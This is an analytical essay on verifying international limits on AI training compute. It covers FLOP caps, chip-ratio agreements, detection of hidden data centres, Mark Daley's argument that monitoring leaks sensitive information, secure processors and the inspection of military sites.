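A cap of 10^27 FLOP is much easier to check than one of 10^24, because a state could exceed the lower cap within a month at a site that satellites would probably miss. But governments would have to keep lowering the cap as methods improve, which would make it harder to check. If methods improve sixfold a year, a capability that needs 100,000 chips today will need only 10,000 in about 15 months and 1,000 in about 30 months.

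A ratio is less sensitive to hidden chips. In the earlier example, with 6 million chips for A and 4 million for B, a secret site in B with 100,000 chips would move the true split only from 60:40 to 59:41. If B hid a million, the split would be 55:45. A might accept that risk in a gradual contest, but in a very steep one, with m at 10, the hidden million would cut A's chance of prevailing from 98 to 86 per cent.

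MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* concludes that combining several methods would make it highly unlikely that a state could hide a training run by spreading it over many sites. Koopmanschap and Barten are more cautious about detecting single sites, but they acknowledge that intelligence agencies may have capabilities that open research does not show. The two views are compatible if informants and intercepted messages reveal what satellites can't, but this is hard to test from public information.

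### Daley's feedback loop

Mark Daley, the chief AI officer of Canada's Western University, doubts that better tools for finding violations will make agreement easier. In *Proving the Negative* (2026), he starts from Coe and Vaynman's trade-off between transparency and security and argues that AI makes it worse, because the software that detects a forbidden training run can also draw other conclusions from the same data.

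Suppose a data centre reports every hour, with a yes or a no, whether a large training run is in progress. A single answer gives away almost nothing, but a year's 8,760 answers show when each run began and ended, how long the laboratory paused between runs and perhaps when its equipment broke down. A rival could combine this record with satellite pictures and job advertisements, and could store it until it had better software to analyse it.

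Daley expects a state that fears such inferences to hand over less data, which would make its rival less sure that it is complying. Opponents of the treaty in the rival state would use that doubt to demand stricter checks, which would require more access and revive the fear of spying. He finds a precedent in the long debate over a nuclear test ban, in which choosing between three inspections and seven was a political decision about how much doubt to accept. A state could in principle muffle an underground explosion by setting it off in a large cavity. Opponents of a ban assumed that this would be easy, while supporters stressed the difficulty and the consequences of getting caught.

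In terms of Coe and Vaynman's trade-off, better software lowers the minimum access that inspectors need, but it can also lower the maximum that a state will allow. If inspectors needed 40 per cent of a data centre's records and the state would release up to 50 per cent, a deal would be possible. Better software might let the inspectors do their job with 30 per cent. But if it also let them work out the state's research plans from 25 per cent, the state would release less than that and no deal would be possible.

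Daley proposes a remedy he calls filterability. The monitoring system should separate the answer about compliance from all other information, and the inspected state should be able to check what the inspectors collected, kept and passed on. A promise that inspectors will ignore what they shouldn't see is not enough. He cites recent work on minimal disclosure, which measured and reduced leaks in six small verification tasks.

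Those tests show that researchers can measure and reduce leakage when the task is narrow, but not that a whole inspection system could do the same against a government that asks thousands of questions and combines the answers with its own intelligence. Daley himself calls it conjecture that filtering would work against a state adversary. He proposes that both countries' experts test monitoring systems together before negotiating positions become fixed, as seismologists did for the nuclear test ban. That work took two decades, and AI would need a much faster process.

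He explains how talks could go wrong more convincingly than he shows that they must. He doesn't measure how fast either limit changes, and some technology, such as a trusted cluster that releases only a pass or a fail, raises the amount of access a state can tolerate. The loop is also much weaker for a stock cap, because the number of chips in a building changes slowly and counting them reveals little about how they are used.

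### Whether detection would come in time

Daley notes that a system which finds a forbidden run after the state has trained and copied the model provides information but no warning. In Gan's model, the response window is 12 months at the start of a pause and less than six months two years later. If discovery is equally likely at any moment and takes T months on average, the chance of discovery within a window of w months is

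1 − e^(−w/T)

For a 90 per cent chance, T has to be 5.2 months at the start and 2.5 months after two years.

Inspectors could probably meet that standard in declared data centres. They can gather evidence from the power test within days, and Koopmanschap and Barten note that inspectors on site could have the electricity cut off if they were still in doubt. The danger there is that the state openly expels the inspectors and uses all its compute. The other side would know immediately, but it would still need to be able to respond.

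Hidden sites are harder to check, and estimates of how long it takes to find one are scarce. In the whistleblower example, reports would come too slowly. If each person has a 0.5 per cent chance of reporting per year, the first report would take eight months on average with 300 people and almost seven years with 30.

But a hidden site would also do research more slowly than a whole country. If B hid 100,000 chips in addition to its 4 million declared ones, the site would have about 2.5 per cent as much compute as the declared stock. Gan assumes that research speed rises with the square root of compute, so the site's research would be about 16 per cent as fast as research using the declared stock. The response window would therefore be longer than in Gan's example, though stolen or published methods would shorten it. On balance, inspectors have a reasonable chance of finding a large secret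 programme in time but a poor chance of finding a small one. Missing a small programme would matter most if better methods or a stolen model made a few thousand chips dangerous.

Gan counts only the resources that monitoring uses and leaves out the harm from spying that worries Daley. If governments counted that harm too, they would monitor less and the pause would fail sooner.

### What governments could check today

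Cooperating governments could already verify limits on new chips and, roughly, on existing ones. Checking rules on how states use their chips depends more on equipment that nobody has yet built or tested against a determined government.

| Limit | Could governments check it today? | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Production of new AI chips | Yes, if the chipmaking countries cooperate | A system for tracking each chip |
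| Stock of existing chips | Approximately | Owners for about a million chips and locations for many more |
| Large runs in declared data centres | Yes, by restricting connections or cutting power | Trusted clusters and secure chips, which would let more permitted work continue |
| 10^27 FLOP, everywhere | Probably | Certainty about large concealed sites |
| 10^24 FLOP, everywhere | No | A way to find sites of about 1,000 chips |

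A secure processor described by Scher and Thiergart could narrow the gap fairly soon. It would sit next to an AI chip inside a tamper-proof case and monitor or restrict what the chip does. They estimated that it would take one to two years to develop and another year to mass-produce and fit to existing chips. Building the same functions into the AI chips themselves would take perhaps three to five years.

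The shortest of these estimated periods would already be ending if counted from November 2024, the date of the survey. But Baker and colleagues found that as of early 2025 hardly anyone was working on most of the specific problems. Funders granted $4.1 million in 2024 for research on this kind of hardware, enough to buy about 137 H100s. It is therefore safer to assume that most of these devices still need the full estimated time.

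### Classified military data centres

These proposals rarely set out a detailed procedure for inspecting classified military data centres, even though a rival would most expect cheating at such sites and a government would be most reluctant to admit inspectors to them. Daley suggests "managed access", in which inspectors ask for a limited visit under agreed rules when other evidence points to a violation. Nuclear inspectors already work in a similar way, accompanied at all times by representatives of the host country.

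Inspectors might be able to check a stock cap without entering the site. They could count chips at the gate as they enter and leave, provided that both sides accepted the starting number. A meter on the power line would give a rough check. At about one kilowatt per H100-equivalent, a site with 200,000 chips should draw around 200 megawatts, and inspectors could ask the operators of a site that drew 300 to explain the difference. But a jump in power use could also reveal that an army was preparing an operation. To limit this risk, the meter could report only a monthly peak, after a delay, though inspectors would then learn of a possible violation later.

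A run cap can't simply exempt these sites. In the earlier 60:40 agreement, B's armed forces used 200,000 chips. At half their top speed, those chips could complete a run of 10^25 FLOP in just over a day and one of 10^27 FLOP in about four months.

The slow connections between pods offer a way around this. A single pod of 128 H100s at half speed would need six months to reach 10^24 FLOP and five years to reach 10^25. If inspectors could confirm the size of the pods and the speed of the cables between them, they would not need to know what the army was running. They would still have to see the equipment, perhaps with screens covered and the host's officers present. An army that wanted to train its own large model would have to use another building, under the same checks as a civilian developer.
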